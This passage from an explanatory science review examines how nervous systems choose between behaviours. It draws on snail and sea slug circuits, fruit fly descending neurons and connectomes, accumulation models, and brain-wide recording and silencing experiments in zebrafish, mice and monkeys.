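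Stimulating the paracerebral neurons, which are command-like cells for feeding, also produced fictive feeding in the isolated nervous system. A1, which helps to produce a different behaviour, strongly inhibited these neurons and suppressed the feeding rhythm.

This explains how the slug avoids swimming and feeding at once, but not why it swims. On any given day, fewer than 30 per cent of slugs swim in response to a strong painful stimulus, according to *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*. The same slug may swim on one day and not on another, and isolated brains vary in the same way. Stimulating a group of serotonin neurons called the As cells strengthens A1's synapses onto the cells it drives, but only in brains that produce the swimming pattern.

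Gillette and Jing (2001), in *The Role of the Escape Swim Motor Network*, report that the As cells also excite serotonin neurons in the feeding and locomotion networks, and may make the animal more alert in general. Different cells in the swimming circuit can therefore push the feeding network in opposite directions. A researcher who stimulated only the As cells might conclude that swimming and feeding help each other.

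Early work on the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* ranked swimming above feeding, and feeding above withdrawal from a touch. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* (2012) describes later evidence that the ranking depends on hunger. A well-fed slug typically avoids a weak food stimulus, and suppresses avoidance only when the stimulus is strong enough to make it feed.

### A pond snail circuit, cell by cell

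In the pond snail *Lymnaea*, withdrawal from a touch takes priority over feeding. Pirger and colleagues starved 16 snails for two days, gave them sugar and touched them with a stiff hair. The snails pulled back and made about three fewer bites in the 20 seconds after the touch than in the 20 seconds before it. The researchers then traced the pathway in brains with the lips still attached.

A touch to the snail's lips produces a burst of spikes in PeD12, an interneuron that is otherwise silent. Electrical synapses connect PeD12 to the motor neurons for withdrawal, so its burst excites them. Injecting current into PeD12 made it fire, which contracted the muscle that pulls the snail back and stopped the feeding movements.

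PeD12 acts on the feeding circuit only indirectly, by exciting a second interneuron, PlB, which inhibits both the interneurons and the motor neurons for feeding. PlB fires steadily while the snail tastes sugar, but too slowly to prevent feeding. After a touch, its firing rate roughly doubles and feeding stops. PlB sends no signals back to PeD12 and does not connect to the motor neurons for withdrawal.

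The researchers tested this pathway by firing or silencing each interneuron while sugar was driving fictive feeding. The table gives the average change in the number of feeding cycles from the 20 seconds before each test to the 20 seconds after.

| Test | Touch alone | With the cell fired or silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Fire PeD12 without a touch | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| Silence PeD12 during a touch | −2.2 | −0.9 |
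| Fire PlB without a touch | −2.6 | −2.1 |
| Silence PlB during a touch | −2.7 | +0.9 |

In three further experiments, the researchers fired PeD12 while holding PlB silent, and feeding continued. PeD12 must therefore stop feeding through PlB.

These experiments show what the nervous system does instead when a neuron is silenced, which the usual test of necessity does not. With PlB silent, a touch no longer stops the feeding rhythm. The case for PeD12 is a little weaker, since silencing it removed only about 60 per cent of the effect. PeD12 is one of a left-right pair, so its partner might account for the rest, or touch signals might reach PlB by another route.

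The two interneurons also have different functions. PlB keeps withdrawal and feeding from happening together but has no part in producing withdrawal, so a snail with PlB silenced would presumably try to do both at once. PeD12 looks more like a place where the snail selects withdrawal, since it promotes withdrawal and suppresses feeding. However, PeD12 does not produce withdrawal alone, because touch also excites the withdrawal motor neurons by other routes.

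Later work gives PlB a larger role. *Interneuronal mechanisms for learning-induced switch in a sensory response* (2021) reports that after snails were trained to avoid sugar, PlB fired more in response to the sugar itself, which could suppress feeding. The paper attributes the decision between approaching and avoiding food to PlB. The result is better evidence about choice than the touch experiment, because the same stimulus leads to a different behaviour after training and PlB's response changes too. But earlier learning in other cells might cause some of that change.

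The ethologist Niko Tinbergen had proposed that competing behaviours inhibit each other, but in the snail the inhibition runs only from withdrawal to feeding. This suits a defence against predators, which has to work even when the animal is hungry. Because feeding cannot override withdrawal, the circuit shows how a fixed priority works but not how a nervous system makes a choice that could go either way.

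Feeding and withdrawal also use different muscles and motor neurons in the snail, whereas swimming and crawling share many of them in the leech. Pirger and colleagues suggest that this is why one circuit can simply inhibit the other in the snail, while the leech's choice depends on which combination of shared cells is active. The idea is plausible, but a few pairs of behaviours in a few animals are weak evidence for a general rule.

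### How the snail starts to feed

Withdrawal in the snail overrides competing behaviours through a simple pathway, but how feeding starts is more complicated. *Distributed network organization underlying feeding behavior in the mollusk Lymnaea* (Benjamin, 2012) reviews work on the roughly 100 neurons that control feeding. An older model placed command neurons at the top of a hierarchy, the pattern generator below them and motor neurons at the bottom. Benjamin argues that the evidence no longer fits this hierarchy.

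Sugar on the lips excites at least ten interneurons that could help start feeding. One type, CT2, fires within one or two seconds and excites N1M, a key cell type in the pattern generator. The taste receptors also excite N1M directly, so the signal can bypass the supposed command neurons. Feeding starts when N1M has received enough excitation from both routes.

N1M also has to be released from inhibition. In a resting snail, another cell type in the pattern generator, N3t, fires continuously and suppresses N1M. Sugar and hunger both slow N3t's firing, and a hungry snail sometimes makes a feeding movement when no food is present. The cells that produce the rhythm therefore also help to determine whether the snail feeds.

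Researchers could make the snail's nervous system produce the feeding rhythm by stimulating one neuron in this circuit, the slow oscillator, and the older model gave it a role in starting feeding. When they silenced it while sugar was on the lips, feeding still began, but the rhythm became slow and irregular. The cell can start feeding when stimulated, as a command neuron would, but its normal role seems to be keeping the rhythm going.

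A motor neuron called B7 does surprisingly well in comparable tests. Making it fire continuously starts the feeding rhythm, and silencing it stops a rhythm that the slow oscillator is driving. B7 can affect the rhythm because electrical synapses connect it back to N1M. This makes it more plausible that a motor neuron could meet the criteria for a command neuron.

More neurons that can start feeding may remain to be found. In *Functional mapping of the molluscan brain guided by synchrotron X-ray tomography* (2025), researchers used an X-ray map to reach a neuron below the surface of the snail's brain. Stimulating it drove feeding cycles for as long as the current lasted. Other cells can also start feeding, which makes it harder to claim that any one of them normally does.

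### Switching on fly neurons with light

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has about 160,000 neurons, far more than a leech, but geneticists can target the same small group of cells in fly after fly. They breed flies in which those cells make a light-sensitive channel, then shine light on the cells to make them fire. Much of this work concerns descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. There are only about 1,300 of them, so whatever the brain contributes to a choice of movement has to pass through a small fraction of the fly's neurons.

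Activating particular descending neurons can make a fly walk, groom, jump or lay eggs. Simpson (2024), in *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila*, warns that such dramatic cases may give a biased picture, because researchers are more likely to notice and study them. Some neurons that start a behaviour when activated have no obvious effect when silenced. The same neuron can produce different behaviours depending on what the fly was doing just before. For example, activating a pair called DNp09 makes flies walk forwards in some experiments and freeze in others.

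Descending neurons can also reflect a choice that depends on the fly's situation. An expanding shape makes a standing fly take off, but can make a flying fly extend its legs to land. The landing neurons DNp07 and DNp10 respond more or less strongly depending on whether the fly is in the air, so the signals they carry out of the brain already combine what the fly sees with what it is doing. Activating these neurons causes landing movements, and silencing them impairs landing.

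Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024), in *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, tested whether command-like descending neurons in fruit flies act alone. They used light to activate three types for five seconds at a time, and recorded the activity of other descending neurons by imaging their fibres in the neck with a microscope. DNp09 made the flies walk forwards, aDN2 made them groom their antennae, and MDN (the "moonwalker" neurons) made them walk backwards.

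All three types activated many more descending neurons than the same light did in control flies. DNp09 had the strongest effect (five flies), followed by aDN2 (three flies), which was slightly weaker, and MDN (nine flies), which was the weakest. To check whether signals from the moving body caused this, the researchers cut the nerve cord and activated DNp09 again. It still activated other descending neurons, so connections within the brain were enough to produce the effect.

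Light can make a neuron fire in ways it never normally would, so Braun and colleagues also recorded from flies that moved without light stimulation. During backward walking, the population's activity was similar whether the light or the fly had started the movement. Activating DNp09 produced a less natural pattern, because although most of the recruited cells were also active during ordinary forward walking, a small group responded strongly to the light and was silent when flies walked spontaneously.

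### Flies without heads

Recordings showed that the other descending neurons were active. To test whether the flies needed them, Braun and colleagues removed the flies' heads and sealed the necks. A headless fly can live for hours, and light can still activate the severed fibres of its descending neurons. These fibres can excite the nerve cord but can no longer recruit other descending neurons in the brain.

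The researchers tested five flies of each type, ten times each, before and after removing the head. The connection counts in the table come from a wiring map of a female fly's brain.

| Neurons activated | Other descending neurons they contact directly | Intact fly | Headless fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNp09 (2 cells) | 32 | Walks forwards | Contracts its abdomen |
| aDN2 (2 cells) | 23 | Grooms its antennae | Moves its front legs towards its neck |
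| MDN (4 cells) | 14 | Walks backwards | Walks backwards |

Backward walking did not differ significantly between intact and headless flies, but headless flies made simpler movements in place of forward walking and antennal grooming. Braun and colleagues conclude that DNp09 and aDN2 need a network of other descending neurons to produce the full behaviour, while MDN can largely rely on circuits in the nerve cord.

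Removing the head is a crude way to disconnect a network because the fly also loses its eyes, its antennae and all other signals from the brain. It therefore cannot groom its antennae. The researchers tried a gentler method, silencing descending neurons in the lower part of the brain with light, but this made the flies groom. The MDN result at least shows that losing the head does not prevent walking in general.

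The explanation predicts that neurons with many connections to other descending neurons should stop producing their usual behaviour when the head is removed, while neurons with few should still produce theirs. The best support comes from a test of nine more neuron types, which the researchers chose from the wiring map. DNb02, which contacts 20 other descending neurons, made intact flies turn but only made headless flies bend their front legs. DNg14, which contacts none, made the abdomen dip and vibrate with or without the head. The other seven broadly fitted the same pattern.

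These results show that DNp09 is sufficient for forward walking in an intact fly because it can recruit a network. When that network is missing, activating the same cells only makes the abdomen contract. Aggressive displays follow a similar pattern. In a 2026 Caltech thesis, Cao studied a small cluster of brain cells that is necessary and sufficient for the fly's wing threat. Cao had expected each type of downstream neuron to control one part of the display, but found that the types work in combination.

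Kristan interprets the leech recordings as showing that a large population of neurons makes the choice and command neurons then carry it out. Braun and colleagues found the opposite order for these fly behaviours, with a few cells firing first and a population then helping to produce the movement. The two findings are compatible because the experimenters used light to make DNp09 fire, in place of whatever normally triggers it, and that earlier step could still involve thousands of cells.

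### A pair of neurons that makes a larva glue itself down

Some complex behaviours seem to depend on very few cells. At the end of its growth, a fruit fly larva releases glue from its salivary glands, spreads it under its body and sticks itself to a surface before turning into a pupa. It does this once, in a sequence of contractions and head-waving. Fernandez-Acosta and colleagues traced the behaviour to a pair of descending neurons that release a small protein called myoinhibiting peptide. The "single" command neuron in their title is therefore one type of cell, found on both sides of the nervous system.

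Silencing the pair by hyperpolarising it eliminated the gluing behaviour. Activating it with light made larvae perform something similar to the behaviour, but only during a limited period of development. Besides starting the behaviour, the pair shapes how the larva carries it out, because its peptide acts on neurons in the nerve cord to adjust individual parts of the sequence.

This is strong evidence for a command neuron, but, as usual, the neurons are sufficient only under certain conditions. Hormones have to prepare the larva first, and activating the neurons outside the right period does not have the same effect. *The steroid-hormone ecdysone coordinates parallel pupariation neuromotor and morphogenetic subprograms* reports that larvae with a defect in either of two genes in this hormonal pathway keep the glue in their salivary glands and never perform the behaviour.

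The experiments compared gluing with not gluing, so the larva had no second behaviour to choose, unlike a leech responding to touch and water depth. A larva at this stage also has little to decide, because the hormone surge has already started its transformation. The result shows that two cells can control a complicated sequence, but not whether they could select it over another.

### What a wiring map can show about a choice

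A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers make one by cutting the tissue into very thin slices, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and following each neuron from one slice to the next. The map can reveal connections through which behaviours might compete that nobody would otherwise have thought to test.

Braun and colleagues used the fly brain map to sort descending neurons into clusters whose members had many connections with one another. Connections within a cluster were mostly excitatory, while those between clusters were mainly inhibitory. Four neurons in a cluster associated with take-off each inhibited between 41 and 96 cells in a cluster associated with walking. When the researchers shuffled the connections at random, the inhibition between clusters became weaker and more even.

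This looks much like the first of Kristan's two pictures, in which groups of cells for different behaviours inhibit one another, but the clusters do not match behaviours neatly. The neurons for forward and backward walking belong to the same two clusters, which mainly separate cells on the right of the brain from cells on the left. A fly can't walk forwards and backwards at once, so inhibition between clusters cannot fully explain how it chooses.

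Even two groups that clearly inhibit each other need not compete until one wins. Let x and y be the activity of two such groups, a and b the excitation each receives, and w the strength of the inhibition. In a simple model, the groups settle where

x = a − w y

y = b − w x

with any negative value replaced by zero. Suppose a is 11 and b is 10. If w is 0.5, x settles at 8 and y at 6, and both groups stay active. If w is 2, the circuit can settle with x at 11 and y at zero, or with x at zero and y at 10. Which of these happens depends on which group was more active at the start, so the weaker input can win.

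The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases. The number of synapses gives a rough idea of w, but a chemical such as serotonin can change a synapse's strength without changing the number. The leech's P cells have the same connections before and during a meal, so a map of them probably wouldn't show that the leech had stopped responding to touch. A map also doesn't record the neural activity already present when a stimulus arrives.

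Until recently, researchers had separate maps of the fly's brain and nerve cord, made from different animals. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps both in one adult female, so researchers can now follow a descending neuron from its inputs in the brain to the muscles it affects. Correcting the software's errors in the map took 155 people about three and a half years.

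One neuron can influence another through many routes, so Bates and colleagues estimated the strength of that influence by giving each connection a weight equal to its share of the receiving cell's input synapses. If neuron A supplies 20 of B's 100 input synapses and B supplies 30 of C's 100, the influence of A on C along this route is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. The researchers added up all the routes and put the result on a logarithmic scale for about 24 billion pairs of neurons.

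The fruit fly study found that the neurons controlling a body part are usually influenced most strongly by sensory neurons in the same part. Ascending and descending neurons link these local loops, and brain regions involved in learning and navigation can influence the links. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, a news story about an early version of the study, presented this as a challenge to the idea of centralised control. The study is good evidence that control of movement is distributed, but weaker evidence about choices, because a connection with a small influence may matter a great deal when two behaviours are almost equally likely.

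The scores also treat excitation and inhibition alike. If researchers calculated them for the pond snail, PeD12 might score highly for its influence on the feeding motor neurons, but the score would not show that this influence stops feeding. PeD12's effect on withdrawal would be easy to miss, because it works through electrical synapses and the method counts only chemical ones. Bates and colleagues warn that the scores are "no substitute for experiments".

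The map is also incomplete. Only 18 per cent of its synapses have identified cells on both sides, although the connections between known cell types agree well with earlier maps. The map also comes from one fly, and a reviewer of Cheong and colleagues' *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, which analyses a male fly's nerve cord, raised the same problem of small samples. A male map of the whole central nervous system now exists too and will help researchers find out which connections vary, but a few maps cannot show how wiring relates to differences in behaviour.

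In *The Drosophila connectome reveals Axo-Axonic Synapses on Descending Neurons*, Ceballos and colleagues (2026) searched the male fly's nerve cord for synapses onto the fibres of all 1,314 descending neurons. A synapse there can strengthen or block a signal after it has left the brain. They found such connections between more than 8,000 pairs of descending neurons, about one per cent of the possible pairs.

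The map also showed eight ascending neurons that contact the fibres of the giant fibre neurons, which trigger the fly's fastest escape jump. The researchers confirmed that these eight cells release an excitatory chemical. When they activated the cells with light, the giant fibres became easier to excite. Rodrigo Pena, the senior researcher, described the wider network as decentralised and robust (Galoustian, 2026, *FAU Study Maps Brain Blueprint of a Fly's Split-Second Great Escape*).

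If signals from the nerve cord can make an escape command more likely to get through, the activity of a descending neuron in the brain does not completely determine what the fly will do. An approaching shape can make a fly freeze, take off quickly or take off more slowly with better control, and making the giant fibres more excitable does not necessarily change which of these the fly chooses. To find out whether the eight cells help select the response, researchers would have to silence them while all three were possible and count how often the fly did each.

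## Recording and inactivating large populations in fish, mice and monkeys

A mouse brain has tens of millions of neurons, so researchers cannot work through it cell by cell as they did with parts of the leech ganglion. They usually start with an idea of what neural activity should look like during a decision, then search for areas that show it. In most of these experiments, an animal judges an unclear stimulus and reports its choice by moving left or right.

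### Adding up evidence

The most common idea is that the brain adds up evidence until it has enough. Suppose a monkey watches a patch of dots, some drifting in one direction and the rest moving at random, and has to look at a target on the left or right to report the direction. Each moment of motion provides a little noisy evidence. If x is the running total, then after a short time Δt

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + μ Δt + σ √Δt z

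Here μ is the strength of the motion (positive for rightward, negative for leftward), σ is the amount of noise, and z is a random number drawn each time from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The total starts at zero. The monkey chooses right if the total reaches the upper threshold, B, first and left if it reaches −B first.

In this model, the chance of a correct choice is 1/(1 + e^(−2μB/σ²)), and the average decision time is (B/μ) tanh(μB/σ²). If B, σ and μ are all 1, the monkey is correct 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. Doubling the strength of the motion (μ) raises accuracy to 98 per cent and cuts the average time to 0.48 seconds. Doubling the threshold (B) instead also raises accuracy to 98 per cent, but increases the average time to 1.93 seconds.

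If neurons carry this running total, their firing should rise before one choice and fall before the other, and change faster when the motion is stronger. *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition* describes such activity, which accumulates a "weight of evidence" for or against each alternative. The best-known examples come from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the monkey's cortex. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) averaged the activity of 113 LIP neurons and found the expected ramps, with slopes that depended on the strength of the motion.

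Fish may use a similar process. The review *From perception to behavior* reports that whole-brain imaging in zebrafish has revealed separate clusters of hindbrain neurons whose activity resembles the running total, the threshold and the command to move.

However, a ramp in a neuron's average firing rate does not prove that the neuron is adding up evidence. If its firing jumped abruptly at a different moment on each trial, the average over many trials would still climb smoothly.

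### Choice probability

Researchers also measure how closely a neuron's activity follows the animal's choices when the stimulus stays the same, usually with choice probability. This is the chance that the neuron fired more spikes on a randomly selected trial that ended in its preferred choice than on a randomly selected trial that ended in the other choice, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's activity does not predict the choice, and a value of 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly.

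Suppose a neuron fired 12, 15, 17 and 20 spikes on four trials with a rightward choice, and 10, 13, 15 and 16 on four with a leftward choice. There are 16 ways to pair a rightward trial with a leftward one. The rightward count is higher in 11 pairs and equal in one, which counts as half, so the choice probability is 11.5/16, or 0.72.

Katz and colleagues calculated this from trials with exactly repeated stimuli that contained no net motion on average. The mean was 0.70 in LIP but only 0.54 in the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to visual motion. If the spike counts follow bell curves of equal width, someone guessing the monkey's choice from a typical neuron would be right about 64 per cent of the time in LIP and 53 per cent in MT.

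To predict a choice from many neurons at once, researchers train a decoder. A common type, logistic regression, gives each neuron's spike count a weight, much like the linear discriminant in the leech study, and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the spike counts, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b allows for a general preference for one side.

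Slow changes during a session can make a decoder's results misleading, even when researchers test it on trials they did not use to train it. Suppose a mouse turns right on 70 per cent of trials in the first half of a session and 30 per cent in the second. Meanwhile, the mouse becomes drowsier and one neuron's firing falls. A decoder that predicts "right" whenever this neuron is firing fast will be correct 70 per cent of the time, although the neuron may be unrelated to either turn.

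### Predicting a zebrafish's turn

Zebrafish larvae are small and transparent, so a microscope can follow activity throughout the brain. Neuroscience News' *How decisions unfold* describes how Qian Lin, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues used this method in 2020 to study larvae that had learned to escape heat. A laser gently warmed the water until the larva flicked its tail in the trained direction, which was right for some larvae and left for others. After about 15 repeats, the fish typically responded around 20 seconds after the heating began, and about 80 per cent of their movements were in the trained direction.

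The researchers tracked about 5,000 of the most active neurons during the wait. Around ten seconds before a movement, the pattern of activity differed between correct and incorrect turns. They used these patterns to predict what a fish would do on a single trial, with about 80 per cent accuracy. The cerebellum, a region better known for coordinating movement, was especially informative. The difference in activity between its two halves predicted the direction of the turn, and how fast activity rose in both halves predicted when the turn would happen. According to the trade publication GEN, most of this early activity came from granule cells, a type of small neuron.

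The accuracy is less impressive if it includes all trials. The fish turned in the trained direction about 80 per cent of the time, so always guessing that direction would have been right equally often. Predicting direction is therefore useful only to the extent that it identifies the fish's mistakes in advance. The prediction of timing does not have this problem.

The fish's choice may be predictable ten seconds ahead even if the fish has not yet decided. In the accumulation model, an animal may start a trial with a bias, so that its total begins above zero. If the total starts 60 per cent of the way from zero to the upper threshold and no further evidence arrives, it will reach that threshold first 80 per cent of the time. An observer who knew the starting point could then predict the choice with 80 per cent accuracy before the outcome was settled.

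*Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* reports a similar pattern in larvae responding to visual stimuli. Activity differed between trials that ended in left turns and those that ended in right turns even before the stimulus appeared, but a much stronger ramp began only about one second before the turn. The leech recordings could have missed a similar early difference.

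Some evidence suggests that the cerebellum influences the fish's choice as well as predicting it. *Involvement of Cerebellar Neural Circuits in Active Avoidance Conditioning in Zebrafish* notes that damaging it affected which way larvae turned in the heat experiment. In the paper's own experiments, on adult fish, genetically inhibiting cerebellar granule cells severely impaired learning to avoid an unpleasant stimulus but left ordinary swimming intact. Damage to the cerebellum could therefore affect turns by disrupting what the fish has learned, even if another part of the brain chooses the direction on each trial.

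### Separating choice from movement in mice

A neuron that fires before a mouse turns left may help select that turn, or it may fire before any movement. *Distributed coding of choice, action, and engagement across the mouse brain* (Steinmetz, Zatka-Haas and colleagues, 2019) describes a task designed to distinguish these possibilities. Mice turned a small wheel to show whether a striped pattern on their left or right had the higher contrast. If there was no pattern, they earned water by keeping the wheel still. If the two patterns had equal contrast, the researchers rewarded left or right turns at random. The same stimulus could therefore lead to a left turn, a right turn or no movement.

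The researchers used Neuropixels probes, thin shafts with hundreds of recording sites. They made 92 insertions in ten mice and recorded 29,134 neurons, of which they could place 22,458 in 42 brain regions. They modeled each neuron's firing from the stimulus and the start and direction of a movement. They then removed one of these components and checked whether the model became worse at predicting firing on trials not used to fit it.

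Neurons in nearly every region became active before a movement, but most fired in the same way for left and right turns. The researchers found the few that fired differently for the two directions mainly in frontal cortex, the basal ganglia, the midbrain and parts of the thalamus. An experiment that only compared moving with staying still, like the usual tests of a command neuron, would not have separated the two groups.

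When choice neurons are rare, false positives may make up a noticeable share of those identified, even with a strict statistical test. The test had a false-positive rate of about 0.3 per cent. In the midbrain, however, 53 of 54 choice neurons preferred turns towards the side opposite the recording. False positives should prefer each side about equally often, so chance cannot explain that result. The forebrain neurons were more evenly divided, with 29 preferring the opposite side and 19 the same side, so this check provides little evidence about them, but a separate analysis using choice probability gave similar results.

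Choice signals emerged in frontal cortex, the striatum (part of the basal ganglia) and the midbrain with no detectable difference in timing. The researchers could detect delays of about 40 milliseconds, since they found a lag of that size between visual and frontal cortex. They suggest that the choice areas form a loop in which each influences the others. If so, there may be no useful answer to which area chose first.

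### The brain-wide map

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of European and US research groups, extended this approach to most of the mouse brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, made with 699 probes covering 279 brain areas. The recordings contained 621,733 units, some of which combined spikes from several neurons. Of these units, 75,708 met the researchers' standard for well-isolated single neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of those in 201 regions.

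On each trial, a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, and then the favoured side switched without warning. On some trials the pattern was invisible, but the mice still chose the rewarded side 58.7 per cent of the time because they had learned which side was more likely. Across all trials they were correct 81.4 per cent of the time.

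To find choice signals, the researchers tried to decode whether the choice was left or right from activity in the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. They succeeded in many regions, including parts of the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest signals came from the gigantocellular reticular nucleus, a hindbrain region involved in movement. Signals in the cortex were generally weaker.

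A decoder can pick up the stimulus as well as the choice, because a well-trained mouse usually turns the way the stimulus indicates. The researchers therefore also tested single neurons while holding the stimulus and the favoured side constant. About 4 per cent of neurons fired differently for left and right choices in that last tenth of a second. In the first tenth of a second after the stimulus appeared, only 0.5 per cent fired differently depending on which side it was on.

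They also checked whether slow drifts could explain apparent signals. To test decoding of the stimulus side, for example, they generated sequences of trials that followed the same rules as the real ones but the mouse had never seen. If a decoder could "predict" these too, drift was inflating its score.

Some of the earliest choice signals arose almost together in part of the thalamus and in visual and nearby areas of cortex, then appeared more widely. However, the researchers dated each signal to the moment it first reached 70 per cent of its own maximum. An area with a weak signal that levels off quickly can get an earlier date than one whose signal starts at the same moment but keeps growing. This dating method may partly explain why the strong hindbrain signals had only moderate latencies.

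This map shows choice signals in more places than Steinmetz and colleagues found, partly because it includes the hindbrain and cerebellum, which they did not record. Training may also spread these signals. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, recorded neurons in mice learning to report changes in an unclear visual stimulus. After learning, small groups of neurons in most brain areas accumulated evidence.

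Meshulam and colleagues argue that their results rule out a model in which only a few brain systems serve a given behaviour. The recordings show that many systems are active in relation to the behaviour, but not how many the mouse needs in order to choose, because the researchers did not silence any of them.

### Silencing an area full of choice signals

After recording from LIP and MT, Katz and colleagues silenced each area in two monkeys with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing but does not block fibres passing through. They used an array of electrodes beside the injection to confirm that the local neurons had stopped firing.

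The monkeys watched just over a second of motion, then looked towards one of two targets. The researchers summarised the choices with a curve,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

where P is the proportion of choices towards one target and x is the strength of motion in that direction. The slope, β, measures how sensitive the monkey is to the motion. A change in α shifts the whole curve, giving the monkey a bias towards one side.

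Silencing MT reduced β by an average of 68.5 per cent across six sessions. A monkey that had previously judged a motion correctly 90 per cent of the time would then judge it correctly only about 67 per cent of the time. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, so the monkeys had not simply become tired or inattentive.

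LIP had the stronger choice signals, but silencing it in 21 sessions reduced β by only 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and produced no detectable bias. In the same example, this reduction would lower accuracy from 90 to 89 per cent.

A monkey that cannot see the motion cannot report its direction, so the damage caused by silencing MT does not show that MT makes the choice. MT could supply evidence to a decision made elsewhere.

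Silencing LIP did, however, affect free choices. When the monkeys could choose between two remembered targets, it reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by about 9 percentage points. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes similar effects of silencing parietal areas and compares choices made by looking with choices made by reaching. As the title indicates, LIP's contribution depended largely on the type of movement. LIP may therefore help select where to look without being essential for judging which way something moved.

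### Did other areas take over?

If other areas can do the same job, silencing LIP might have little effect even though LIP normally contributes to the decision. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of recovery within and between sessions but found none. They also placed both targets on the side affected by the drug, to reduce any help from LIP in the other half of the brain, and silencing still had no clear effect.

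In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced LIP in four monkeys. They first mapped where LIP contained neurons that stayed active while a monkey planned an eye movement, then silenced about 1.5 times the volume silenced in the earlier study. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers used muscimol in three monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to give neurons an inhibitory receptor, which they activated with a drug.

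All four monkeys initially chose the target opposite the silenced area less often. In pooled data from the sessions with a clear early bias, the monkeys were correct on only about 60 per cent of trials when that target was the right answer, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when the other target was. The bias faded and had almost disappeared by the 500th trial. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

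LIP's neurons remained silent throughout each session, so LIP itself had not recovered. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side in a simple test. They had recovered only in the trained task, presumably because other neurons had taken over. These could be in the LIP of the other hemisphere, in frontal areas, or in parts of the same LIP that the drug did not reach.

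Choosing sessions that began with a large bias exaggerates the later decline, because some of those early biases will have been large by chance. But the decline between sessions does not depend on this selection, so compensation remains the best explanation.

Compensation is a less certain explanation for the earlier negative result. Katz and colleagues' sessions had a median length of 409 trials, and a bias that faded steadily to zero over 400 trials would still average about half its initial size over such a session. Repeated sessions would weaken the bias further, but Katz and colleagues looked for that too. The smaller volume they silenced may matter more, since the LIP neurons that were still active could have compensated almost at once. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the motion in the earlier task was so conspicuous that the monkeys had less need to add up evidence over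 time.

Compensation can be even faster. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed MT neurons with light and found signs of compensation within a single trial, so briefer silencing does not completely remove the problem.

The new results also do not establish what LIP does. Silencing it mainly biased the monkeys against one side and had inconsistent effects on their sensitivity to the evidence. This could be because LIP in the other half of the brain still represented the evidence for both options, or because LIP made one target more attractive without adding up evidence about motion. Electrically stimulating LIP in an earlier experiment produced a small bias towards one target, but Katz and colleagues object that the current could have activated connected areas.

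Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity": an area can contribute to a decision even if the animal can decide without it. Conversely, suddenly silencing one area can disrupt others that depend on its input, so an animal may fail at a task even though the silenced area did not perform the disrupted computation.

### How a choice signal can appear without a choice

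The contrast between MT and LIP becomes less surprising once choice probability is separated from influence. Suppose that the sign of a total determines the choice, and that all activity is normally distributed. A neuron whose activity has a correlation of ρ with the total then has a choice probability of

½ + (2/π) arctan(ρ / √(2 − ρ²))

The table gives three examples.

| Neuron | ρ | Choice probability |
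|---|---|---|
| One of 100 independent neurons that contribute equally to the total | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| A neuron with no influence that shares noise with the contributors | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| A neuron that receives a noisy copy of the total | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The neurons that produce the choice have the lowest choice probability, because each supplies only a hundredth of the total. Their value is close to the average in MT, while the value for the neuron that receives a copy matches the average in LIP. This does not prove that LIP only receives a copy, but it shows that ranking areas by choice probability can put them in the wrong order.

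Copies of a decision signal can also travel back from the areas that form the decision to the sensory areas that supplied the evidence. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* argues that the choice probabilities of parietal neurons in monkeys may come from such feedback.

Choice signals can also come from preparation for movement. In the brain-wide map, the facial motor nucleus, which controls muscles of the face, had some of the strongest choice signals. Mice turn the wheel with their paws, so the choice is unlikely to be made there. The activity probably reflects facial movements that accompany a turn, or preparation for them. The researchers analysed only activity from before the wheel moved, but muscles start to contract before then.

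Some choice signals are less closely tied to movement. In *Distributed context-dependent choice information in mouse posterior cortex*, Orlandi, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2023) found that choice-related patterns there were nearly independent of those related to the stimulus and to movement. An independent pattern could still be a copy of a decision made elsewhere. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and Carandini (2021) ask more generally whether the widespread activity before movements is necessary, since inactivating the cortex has little effect on some well-practised behaviours.

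Arousal can affect many brain areas at once. Steinmetz and colleagues found that brain activity before the stimulus predicted whether a mouse would respond. On trials when it responded, firing beforehand was lower in the cortex and higher in many deeper regions. This activity does not specify left or right, but if a mouse tends to choose one side when alert and the other when not, arousal will also predict which side it chooses.

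### Recording and silencing together

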